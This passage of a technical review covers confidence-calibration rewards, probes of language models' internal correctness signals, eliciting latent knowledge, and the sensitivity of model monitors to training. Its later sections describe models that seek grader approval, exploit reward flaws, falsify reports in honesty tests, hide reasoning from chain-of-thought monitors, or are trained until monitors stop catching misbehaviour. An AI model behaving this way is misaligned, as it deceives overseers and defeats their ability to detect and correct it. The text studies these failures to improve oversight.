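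Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose one answer has a 0.8 chance of being right and another has a 0.6 chance. The first earns 0.64 on average if the model reports its confidence honestly and 0.60 if it claims certainty, while the second earns 0.36 with honest confidence. Under a pure Brier score, the model could gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, but here that earns nothing. The average reward is exactly twice what the buyer of tickets at random prices earns on average.

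Some proper scoring rules cannot replace the Brier score here. With the logarithmic score, a model that is correct with probability p and reports p as its confidence would earn p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average, which is negative when p is below about 0.65. It could then earn more, a reward of zero, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to rules whose penalties are suitably bounded.

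The table compares the untrained model with models trained on each reward. "Confidence" means stated confidence, and "other questions" are question sets that differ from the training questions.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Texts, correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
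| Texts, with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness alone | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, with Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the instructions, which also asked the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. When the researchers gave the same instructions to the model trained on correctness alone, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

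On unfamiliar questions, the stated confidences were still too high, and they also contradicted one another. If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidences in the different answers should add up to no more than 1. Beliefs that break this rule are incoherent in de Finetti's sense. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and found totals close to 1 on the kind of question used in training, but often above 1 on other kinds.

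### Whether calibration costs accuracy

The same reward did more harm when Ma and colleagues tested it on harder mathematics. They attribute this to a conflict between correctness and calibration. An overconfident model's more confident solutions still tend to be right more often, so training for correctness makes those solutions more common and raises average confidence. Calibration requires lower confidence. But in their proof, they hold the model's accuracy fixed when deriving how to improve calibration. Greater accuracy also reduces overconfidence, so the conflict needn't be as general as they claim.

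The form of the reward suggests another explanation. When a model states confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. On a hard question, a well-calibrated model might state 0.1, so a right answer would earn only 0.2 more than a wrong one, instead of the usual 1. Variations in stated confidence may then affect the reward about as much as correctness does.

To avoid the conflict, Ma and colleagues' own method gives separate rewards to separate parts of the response. The reward for correctness adjusts only the reasoning and answer, and the reward for confidence adjusts only the stated confidence, although both change the same network. The target for the stated confidence is halfway between the solution's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right solutions in its group. If two of eight solutions are right, the target is 0.625 for a right solution and 0.125 for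 a wrong one.

| | Correctness alone | With Brier term | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 90.4% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy, AIME 2024 | 42.5% | 32.8% | 41.6% |
| Accuracy, AIME 2025 | 29.2% | 24.1% | 28.3% |
| Average accuracy, five sets | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Average calibration error of stated confidence | 0.372 | 0.139 | 0.128 |

The Brier term lowered accuracy by almost nothing on MATH-500, the easiest set, and by the most on the AIME competitions, as expected from the 2q argument. But each AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap of about ten points in 2024 amounts to roughly three problems. The comparison also favours the model rewarded only for correctness, because it didn't have to state a confidence in the accuracy tests. When the researchers asked it to, its average accuracy fell to 57.4%. The model trained with separate rewards stated its confidence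 without losing accuracy.

It is less clear why the separate rewards produced such good calibration. Ma and colleagues prove that their approach leads to the right confidence under a proper scoring rule, but they penalize the absolute distance from the target, which is not proper in this case. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time and can't tell its right solutions from its wrong ones will do best by stating a confidence of 0.125, half the true chance.

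In *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the model predicts whether each answer will succeed before a program grades it. The model gets no reward for accurate predictions, but when a prediction is wrong, training gives that answer more weight, typically double.

On science questions, this reduced the share of predicted successes that failed at the end of training from 34.2% to between 20.9% and 24.9%, depending on the extra weight. Average accuracy rose from 63.0% to between 64.0% and 65.8%. However, giving extra weight to random answers raised accuracy to 65.4%, so the predictions probably didn't cause that gain. Using them does seem to have improved calibration, since random weighting reduced the share of failures only to 33.3%. On tasks that required using tools, the advantage over random weighting was smaller, and it disappeared at the highest weight.

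A single answer, even with a good confidence, omits the model's confidence in the alternatives. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers with a confidence in each, and rewarded it for the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty. They compared its first answer with that of a model trained to give one answer and a confidence. The three-answer model's first answer was right less often on medical diagnosis (43% against 55%), about as often on questions about texts (19% against 17%), and more often on programming tasks (48% against 27%). The diagnosis task has several acceptable answers, and the three-answer model found more of them in total. Whether it performs worse therefore depends on whether the user wants one good answer or a range of them.

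### What remains in the internal activity

Ma and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict whether answers from their model trained for correctness were right. The classifier did poorly, and they concluded that training had distorted the model's internal representation. But the classifier's only input was the probabilities of possible tokens, and the model's internal activity could contain information that those probabilities don't.

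Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied that activity in six reasoning models. Such models often reach an answer, write "wait" and try again, so one response may contain several answers. The researchers used another language model to find and check each answer. They then trained probes to predict whether each answer was right from the reasoning model's activity at the end of that attempt.

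Probes on a model with 8 billion parameters had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.84 on three sets of mathematics problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The AUROC was higher for the largest models, reaching over 0.9 on AIME problems. Many of the probes were linear. The probes' calibration error was usually 0.1 or less, partly because they were trained on graded answers. Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems worked fairly well on others, but a probe trained on grade-school problems had an AUROC of only 0.56 on logic puzzles. This suggests that the probes relied partly on subject-specific features.

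A probe of the model's activity could predict whether an answer would be right before the model wrote it. A tenth of the way through an attempt, the probe was 65% accurate, compared with a peak of 79%. Some of this accuracy may come from recognising easy problems, where success is likely from the start.

When the researchers stopped the model as soon as a probe rated its latest answer likely enough to be correct, they shortened its reasoning by up to 24% without reducing accuracy. They conclude that the models have information about correctness but fail to use it efficiently. Another explanation is that a reward for correctness alone doesn't penalise long reasoning, so training gave the models little incentive to stop checking answers they already represented as probably correct.

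A related quantity is how much of the reasoning remains. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), linear probes were about 29% accurate at predicting which tenth of its reasoning a model had reached, compared with 10% by chance. As with the probes for correctness, these results don't show whether the model uses the information.

### A signal that changes what the model does

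Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked inside Qwen3-8B for something like a value function, an estimate of whether the current approach will succeed. They tested whether the model uses this estimate as well as whether it can be decoded. To find it, they wrote 300 artificial conversations with the help of another model. In each, an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1. In the paragraph after the assistant discovers the rule, the researchers compared the model's activity before and after the assistant satisfies the rule. The average difference gave them a direction, the "value axis".

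The axis also mattered for other tasks. On AIME problems, activity along it was higher when the model was about to write that its answer was correct, and dropped just before the model changed course with words like "wait". On programming problems, activity was higher for correct code than for code with bugs, although the difference was modest for small bugs.

Jiang and colleagues then added the direction to the model's activity or subtracted it. Adding it made the model more likely to say its answer was correct and less likely to say it was incorrect, so the effect wasn't just a bias toward saying yes. The model also changed course less often and wrote fewer comments in its code, while subtracting the direction had the opposite effects. We would expect roughly these changes if the model's estimate of its own success had changed, so they are evidence that it uses such an estimate.

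But training can also shift this estimate without changing the model's chance of being right. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a certain word, such as "grapefruit", by showing them preferred and rejected choices. Among about four options, the preferred word then had the highest value on the axis in 36.2% of cases, up from 21%. When the models had to use their preferred words as names in a program, they also wrote fewer comments, as if they were more confident, although their code was no more likely to work.

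### Before and after reinforcement learning

None of these results shows that rewarding correct answers created the signal. Qwen3-8B had already been through several kinds of training when Jiang and colleagues studied it. Of the six models Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied, five learned by imitating solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and only QwQ-32B learned through reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues compared one of the imitating models with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary model from the same family, and found that probes of the ordinary model were much worse at predicting whether its answers were right. This suggests that learning to write long reasoning makes correctness easier to decode, but it isn't evidence about reward. Each model also wrote its own solutions, and long solutions that include checks may be easier to judge than short ones. As the researchers note, Azaria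 and Mitchell (2023) had already found that a language model's activity after reading a statement predicted well whether the statement was true, so some of the signal existed before models were trained on checkable answers.

The closest comparison is a student report for a Stanford University course, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026). It studied Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model already trained on examples, on Countdown puzzles, which require combining three or four numbers to reach a target. Over 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy rose from 28.6% to 53.5%, and the AUROC of a linear probe for correctness at the end of its reasoning rose from 0.912 to 0.982. The outcome reward therefore made correctness easier to decode, but most of the information was there before reinforcement learning.

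Countdown is an unusually favourable task for such a probe because the model can check a solution by doing the arithmetic, and has often done so by the end of its reasoning. The probe may be detecting the result of that check rather than an estimate made under uncertainty. At random points in the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was only 0.562, both before and after training.

The students also looked for signs that the model recognised a right answer but gave a wrong one. In 490 responses, it wrote a correct solution and then replaced it with a wrong one. The probe's average estimate that the current solution was right fell from 0.856 to 0.154, so the probe found no sign in the activity at the end that the model still favoured its first solution. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied activity from a model's written reasoning into a run where the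 model had to answer immediately. The copied activity could produce the right answer even when the original reasoning had ended in a wrong one. This shows that the activity can contain the right answer, but not that it contains an estimate of which answer is right.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then added the probe's direction to the model's activity at the end of its reasoning. At the three strengths they tried, accuracy was 7.2 percentage points lower, 2.1 points higher and 3.1 points lower than with a random direction. With only 97 cases, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. They conclude that the direction predicts whether an answer is correct but doesn't control it.

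This doesn't conflict with the results of Jiang and colleagues, because the two experiments measured different effects. If the probe's direction represented the model's estimate of its own success, changing it should affect whether the model tries again or the confidence it reports, but wouldn't necessarily make its answer more accurate. Jiang and colleagues tested retries and reported confidence, while Yeung and Ramaswamy tested accuracy after the reasoning had finished.

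When the probe only read the model's activity, choosing the highest-rated of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But when the students used the probe's rating as the reward for further training, accuracy fell by 25 points, because the model learned stylistic features that the probe associated with right answers. An internal estimate used as a reward can therefore be as easy to game as a stated one.

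### Grading written beliefs

A language model that has to gather information over many steps needs beliefs about its surroundings, in addition to any estimate of its chance of being right. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* tracks these beliefs in the game Twenty Questions by measuring the probability that a model assigns to the true answer after each reply. Qwen3 models updated their beliefs poorly, even when the researchers controlled for question quality, but improved after training on examples.

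Designers can grade an agent's beliefs directly if the agent writes them down. In *ABBEL*, Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) built agents that write a summary of their beliefs after each step and then choose their next action from that summary alone.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a code-breaking game. The agent guesses a three-digit code and learns whether each digit is right, in the wrong place or absent. The outcome reward is higher the sooner the agent finds the code. Some agents also received an accuracy reward of 1 whenever their summary listed exactly the digits still possible in each position, and 0 otherwise. The researchers could calculate the correct list from the earlier guesses. They graded each summary separately from the game, so that an agent couldn't get more reward by prolonging the game to write more summaries.

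At first, agents that worked from summaries did much worse than agents that could see the full history. With the outcome reward alone, they learned to find the code almost as often as the full-history agents. With belief grading as well, they overtook the full-history agents, and the biggest improvement over outcome reward alone was in how quickly they found the code. An agent can eventually find the code with a slightly wrong list, but each error tends to waste guesses. The agents therefore learned useful beliefs from the outcome reward alone, but these seem to have been less precise than the beliefs they learned with direct grading.

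In a harder task, the agent had to question a simulated user and then write a program. Nobody could calculate the correct beliefs for this task, so Lidayan and colleagues graded each summary by how well the model could use it to predict the user's latest reply. This rewards keeping new information but doesn't directly check whether the summary is true. After 50 training steps, programs from agents trained with this grading passed 45.6% of tests, compared with 38.4% for agents trained on outcomes alone. After 100 steps, the figures were 45.8% and 46.6%. The final difference means little with only two training runs of each kind, but the grading seems to have made learning faster without improving the final results.

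## Reading an unrewarded quantity out of a trained system

Researchers can test whether a trained system has learned a quantity by training a probe on its internal activity, by editing that activity and seeing what changes, or by calculating the quantity from the system's choices. All three methods are much less certain when nobody knows the right value to check them against.

### When the probe does the calculation

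Researchers train a probe on correct values, so it may learn to calculate the quantity instead of finding it already calculated in the network's activity. Measuring how much information the activity carries about the quantity doesn't resolve this, because the network computes its activity from its input and so can't add information that the input lacked. For example, a full list of sensor readings already determines the probability of a fault, even if nothing counts the alarms.

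*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) concludes that researchers measuring information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. But most researchers want to know how much of the calculation the network has already done, and a complex probe is worse for that purpose.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activity. As a control, they also trained probes to predict a random label, fixed for each word in the vocabulary. The language model can't have represented labels that the researchers made up afterwards, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy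 on the control. A linear probe and a small neural network were about equally good at the real task, but the neural network was much better at the control, so its success on the real task was weaker evidence about what the language model represented.

Control tasks detect memorising, but they can miss arithmetic done by the probe itself. Ten readings from the faulty machine's sensor can form 1,024 sequences. If each sequence had a random label of 0 or 1, a linear probe of the raw readings would do little better than chance, because it has only 11 adjustable numbers. The same kind of probe could predict d, the lead of alarms over non-alarms, perfectly by adding up the readings, so it would be highly selective even though the network had done no counting.

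Running the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network exposes this problem, because the probe would succeed there too. However, equal success doesn't show that the trained network lacks the quantity. It might count the alarms and use the count, while the untrained network only preserves readings that the probe can add up. The most informative result is a simple probe that succeeds on the trained network but fails on both the raw input and an untrained network. Kalburge and Lengyel's criteria are stricter, because they also require the network to have discarded details that don't matter.

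A simple probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong form of the quantity. Suppose a network stores d. Each alarm adds 1 to d, but the probability of a fault rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after the first alarm and only from 0.941 to 0.985 after the third. A linear probe would therefore fit the probability badly, but it would fit the logarithm of the odds perfectly, because that is d multiplied by ln 4. A researcher who tried only the probability might conclude that the network had learned very little.

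### What an edit adds

Even a well-controlled probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Editing the network's activity can show this, as it did when Bush and colleagues redirected their Sokoban agent. But an edit that makes an agent stop repairing machines may have changed the agent's estimate of a fault or simply damaged the network.

A more detailed prediction helps separate these explanations. If an agent trained with many repair costs has counted three more alarms than non-alarms, it should repair at any cost up to 0.985. If an edit lowers the counted difference to one, the agent should now repair at 0.79 and decline at 0.81. After one more alarm, it should repair at any cost up to 0.941. Random damage is unlikely to produce all these changes.

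Failed edits are harder to interpret. A network may keep the count in two places, or recalculate it from readings it still holds, so that changing one copy has no effect. The edit may also create a pattern of activity that never occurs in normal use.

Richens and colleagues argue that using edits to establish that an agent has a world model risks being circular. Researchers who do this look for consistency, meaning that the agent acts after the edit as if the world itself had changed. But an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent that acts well after every such change must already have a causal model. Requiring consistency is therefore almost the same as assuming a causal model from the start.

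This objection is strongest when researchers assume consistency. In an experiment, they may not find it. Bush and colleagues' agent could have ignored their edits, and they didn't need to assume a causal model to observe that it usually took the long route.

The objection also shows why a failed edit is weak evidence against a world model. An agent can have an accurate world model without knowing which variables cause which others. Suppose fever and infection always occurred together in the agent's training. If researchers edit its representation of fever but not of infection, they create a combination it has never encountered, and it may respond badly. It would then fail the test despite having an accurate model of the world it trained in.

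### What choices can reveal

Richens and colleagues' method recovers transition probabilities by asking an agent to choose between goals. It needs no access to the agent's internal activity, so it works even when the developer keeps the network private. The same procedure applies to any agent and environment that meet the theorem's assumptions, while a probe may need retraining whenever either changes. Because the procedure doesn't learn from labelled examples, it also avoids an ambiguity they see in probes, where the world model might be in the agent, in the probe or partly in each.

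The agent has to be competent, because its success connects its choices to the real probabilities. An observer can often fit beliefs to an incompetent agent's choices, but those beliefs may have nothing to do with its environment. Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions of rationality, it acts as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues note that one might assign a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, although acting at random requires no knowledge.

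The observer also has to know what the agent is trying to do. Richens and colleagues compare three problems:

| Problem | What the observer knows | What the observer calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | World model and goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | World model and policy | Goal |
| Their own method | Goal and policy | World model |

In each problem, the observer needs two of the three to calculate the third. The method assumes that the agent pursues the goal it is given. If the agent has learned to pursue something else, such as whatever its grader appears to reward, the calculated probabilities may be wrong.

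Richens and colleagues suggest that their method could help people oversee agents that know more than they do. One obstacle is the difficulty of checking the agent's competence. Another is that the observer has to describe each goal in terms of states, so she can't ask about a state she has no words for or wouldn't recognise.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) studied the case where a system has information that people can't check. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's cameras will show after each possible action, and people choose the actions whose predicted video looks best. But a thief might take the diamond and leave the video looking normal. To make good predictions, the system may have had to represent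 what happened to the diamond, and people would like to read this from its internal activity.

They could train another network, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault using that activity. People would label the training cases, using only those where they were sure what had happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on those cases. The "direct translator" reports the system's own estimate of where the diamond is. The "human simulator" reports what it predicts a person who saw the video would believe. The two give the same answer wherever people are right, but they differ when the video is misleading, which is when the owners most need the truth.

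More labels of the same kind don't help, and mistaken labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 50 wrong because the video misled them. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator only 9,950. Training therefore favours the simulator, because the reporter's reward measures accuracy against human judgement.

Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies and looked for a plausible case in which each would fail. One is to favour simpler reporters, because simulating a person should be complicated. But the system may already contain a model of people that the reporter could reuse, and it might represent the vault in a way so unlike human concepts that translating it would be more complicated than reusing that model. Another is to have better-informed people label harder cases, perhaps with help from AI. The reporter could then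 learn to simulate those people, and it would still be wrong wherever they were. Requiring consistent answers doesn't solve the problem either, because a mistaken person's beliefs can be consistent.

These failures are possible but may not be likely. The report's goal is a method that would work in the worst case, so one plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal. In practice, training might produce the direct translator anyway if a network can represent it more easily.

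### Looking for truth without labels

Collin Burns, Haotian Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and recorded a language model's activity on both. One of the statements must be true and the other false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a probe whose readings fit this pattern. If the probe gives the two statements probabilities p and q, its penalty is

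(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as coherence requires. A probe could satisfy it by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5.

| Reading for "yes", p | Reading for "no", q | First term | Second term | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
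| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows have the same penalty, so a probe that labels every truth as a falsehood does as well as one that labels them correctly. The researchers need other evidence to tell which of the two they have. They also adjust the activity so that the "yes" statements and the "no" statements have the same average, because otherwise the probe could just detect the word "yes".

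Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. When a misleading prompt made a model's answers less accurate, the probes were less affected. So the method found something usually related to the truth and partly independent of what the model wrote.

In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe with zero penalty need not track the truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether its text contains a certain word, a probe could read 1 for the "yes" statement and 0 for the "no" statement when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The penalty is zero because the two readings always add up to 1 and are always decisive. The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can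 find a given property, which requires the network's activity to distinguish the right combinations of the property and the answer.

Their experiments showed that this can happen. They added one of two irrelevant words, "banana" or "shed", to each prompt, and the method often sorted the prompts by that word instead of by the right answer. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to the text, the method tended to find what Alice thought. They deliberately made these features unusually prominent, so the results don't measure how often the method fails on ordinary text. Alice's opinion is the more worrying case because her beliefs are as consistent as the truth, so a search for consistency can find a human simulator as easily as a direct translator.

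Later work has improved the results without removing this ambiguity. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen, Madeline Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They then measured how well probes trained on prompts without these mistakes could find the right answers on prompts that contained Bob's name. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% on questions harder than those the probe was trained on.

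This is encouraging because it shows that a probe can be right when it disagrees with what a model writes. However, the models still had to answer correctly when Bob was absent, so representing the right answer remained useful. The best method also used labels. It works only as well as what a probe learns from easy questions carries over to harder ones, which researchers can measure only where they know the harder questions' answers.

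*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Jiaxin Wen, Zachary Ankner and colleagues, 2025) returned to working without labels supplied by people. Its method searches for labels that are consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On some tasks, including judging solutions to mathematics problems, this worked about as well as training on the correct labels. But it can't find a concept that isn't already prominent in the model, such as one person's unusual taste in poems. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' argument. Searching for consistency works when the truth is the most prominent consistent feature, which is hard to know without labels.

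The internal readouts that OpenAI used routinely in 2026 address an easier problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI runs activation classifiers, which check a model's internal activity at every token it writes. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to bypass safeguards. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Investigators can often check these alarms against a record of what the model did, but no such record exists for a claim about the diamond. Success with these classifiers is therefore weak evidence that a reporter could be trusted on that claim.

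### Changing what a model believes about its reward

Knowing what a grader rewards can also help an agent earn reward, even if the reward never describes the grader's criteria. In the dispute over Turner's essay, Christiano argued that training would favour agents that choose whatever they expect to be rewarded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested language models for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates the safety of AI systems.

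They call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt suggest that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

Such reasoning is evidence of reward-seeking but a poor way to measure it. A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing that belief down, and what it writes often doesn't match what it does. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also unreliable, because the model may not believe the statement. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers that presented the preference as fact.

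If a model reads only that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and then uses them more, there are still several possible explanations. It may be trying to satisfy the grader, it may have inferred that users like them too, or the documents may just have made list comprehensions more likely to come up. To separate these explanations, the researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards list comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops, and taught another copy the reverse. The "grader gap" is the rate at which the first copy uses list comprehensions minus the rate for the second. The table shows what the gap would be for four imaginary models.

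| Imaginary model | Rate when the grader prefers list comprehensions | Rate when leadership prefers them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the grader | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Always follows leadership | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Ignores both and keeps its own habit | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Leans towards the grader | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

Both copies read about both styles, so just mentioning list comprehensions should affect them about equally. The other authorities were the user and, as a control, an invented European Union regulation.

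Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across three features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow during training. When neither authority was the grader, the gaps stayed small and changed less. This suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general.

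The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish its task without the tool. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report. The researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. The two copies behaved similarly for the early version of the model and very differently for the late one. A model like the late one could score well on an honesty test because it believes the test rewards honesty, and the score wouldn't show how it would behave if it believed otherwise.

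The researchers checked the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its rewards. That version's average gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned to exploit such flaws less thoroughly. The researchers also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On one of four coding tests, a set of short Python tasks, every version clearly favoured the authority it had been trained to please.

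The unmodified model had a gap of 33 points, so a moderate gap can occur in a model that nobody trained to exploit its rewards. A gap near zero is also ambiguous, because the documents may have failed to change the model's beliefs. The growing gap in the main result could come from a constant preference for the grader, if later versions of o3 absorbed the documents more thoroughly. The small gaps between other authorities don't rule this out, because a model with no preference between two authorities will show no gap however well it absorbs the documents.

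The evidence supports Christiano's prediction for one training run, but it doesn't show why the model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. The experiment also doesn't locate the belief inside the network. It suggests that the model uses the belief, but the researchers changed the belief through further training, which may have altered other things too.

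Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. A model can be aware of its grader and still disregard it, so this measures what the model represents, not whether it seeks reward.

### Keeping the readout out of the reward

Developers who can read out something undesirable, such as an intention to cheat, may want to penalise the model whenever the readout detects it. But training may then change the readout instead of the behaviour. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 episodes and a monitor catches 90 of them. After training with a penalty for each alarm, the monitor raises only 9 alarms in 1,000 episodes. The model may now cheat in 10 episodes, with the monitor still catching 90% of them, or it may still cheat in 100, with the monitor catching 9%. The penalty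 is the same in both cases, and developers can't tell them apart from the number of alarms. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes the same ambiguity when visible misbehaviour disappears during training.

The Brier term in Damani and colleagues' reward avoids this problem because it scores a model's stated confidence against its results. A penalty for alarms rewards a low reading whether or not it is true, and Yeung and Ramaswamy's attempt to use a probe as a reward had the same weakness.

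Written reasoning is the most widely used readout of this kind because people can read it without a probe. An outcome reward affects the reasoning only indirectly, through the answers and actions it leads to. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), reasoning, like internal activity, may therefore contain information that training discourages a model from showing in its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. If graders also score the reasoning, it comes under the same pressure as the outputs and may stop revealing that information.

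OpenAI tries to prevent this by hiding the reasoning from the graders. In September 2026 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning but should penalise models for exploiting flaws in their test environments. A model can therefore lose reward for cheating, but it loses nothing extra for having written about it.

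Keeping the two apart is difficult in practice. OpenAI found that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning of several earlier models during training. Its analysis showed no clear loss of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. OpenAI couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and still expected monitorability to decline under enough pressure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with the analysis. These incidents suggest that a limited amount of accidental grading does little visible damage, but they can't show how much grading would be harmful.

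Monitorability can also fall for other reasons. OpenAI's earlier study *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't meaningfully reduce it, and that models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports a decline. Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation as calling the decrease "substantial".

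Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in unrelated text. It also says Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour.

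Fewer flags are less reassuring when a model is harder to monitor. If monitors caught 80% of such behaviour in Sol and 40% in Astra, Astra would get half as many flags even if both models behaved the same way. Those percentages are invented, and the true figures may be much closer together. OpenAI's monitors also see a model's actions, which can reveal misconduct even when its reasoning doesn't.

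The overview doesn't attribute the decline to graded reasoning, and the design of the network is another possible cause. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more of their work without writing it down. But several experts Fortune spoke to were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. Whatever the cause, hiding reasoning from graders protects it from only one kind of pressure. If a model can solve a problem without writing out the steps, an outcome reward gives it no reason to write them.

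Developers can notice such a decline if they measure monitorability during training. In November 2026, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it does this both during training and before deployment. Even so, a readout can influence training without being part of the reward. If developers discard every model that sets off too many alarms and train another, they may eventually select one that the monitor fails to catch. This pressure is much weaker than a reward, since choosing one of ten finished models conveys at most 3.3 bits, while a reward can adjust the network after each of millions of episodes. But the pressure grows with every model they reject, so they need some tests that they don't use to choose a model.
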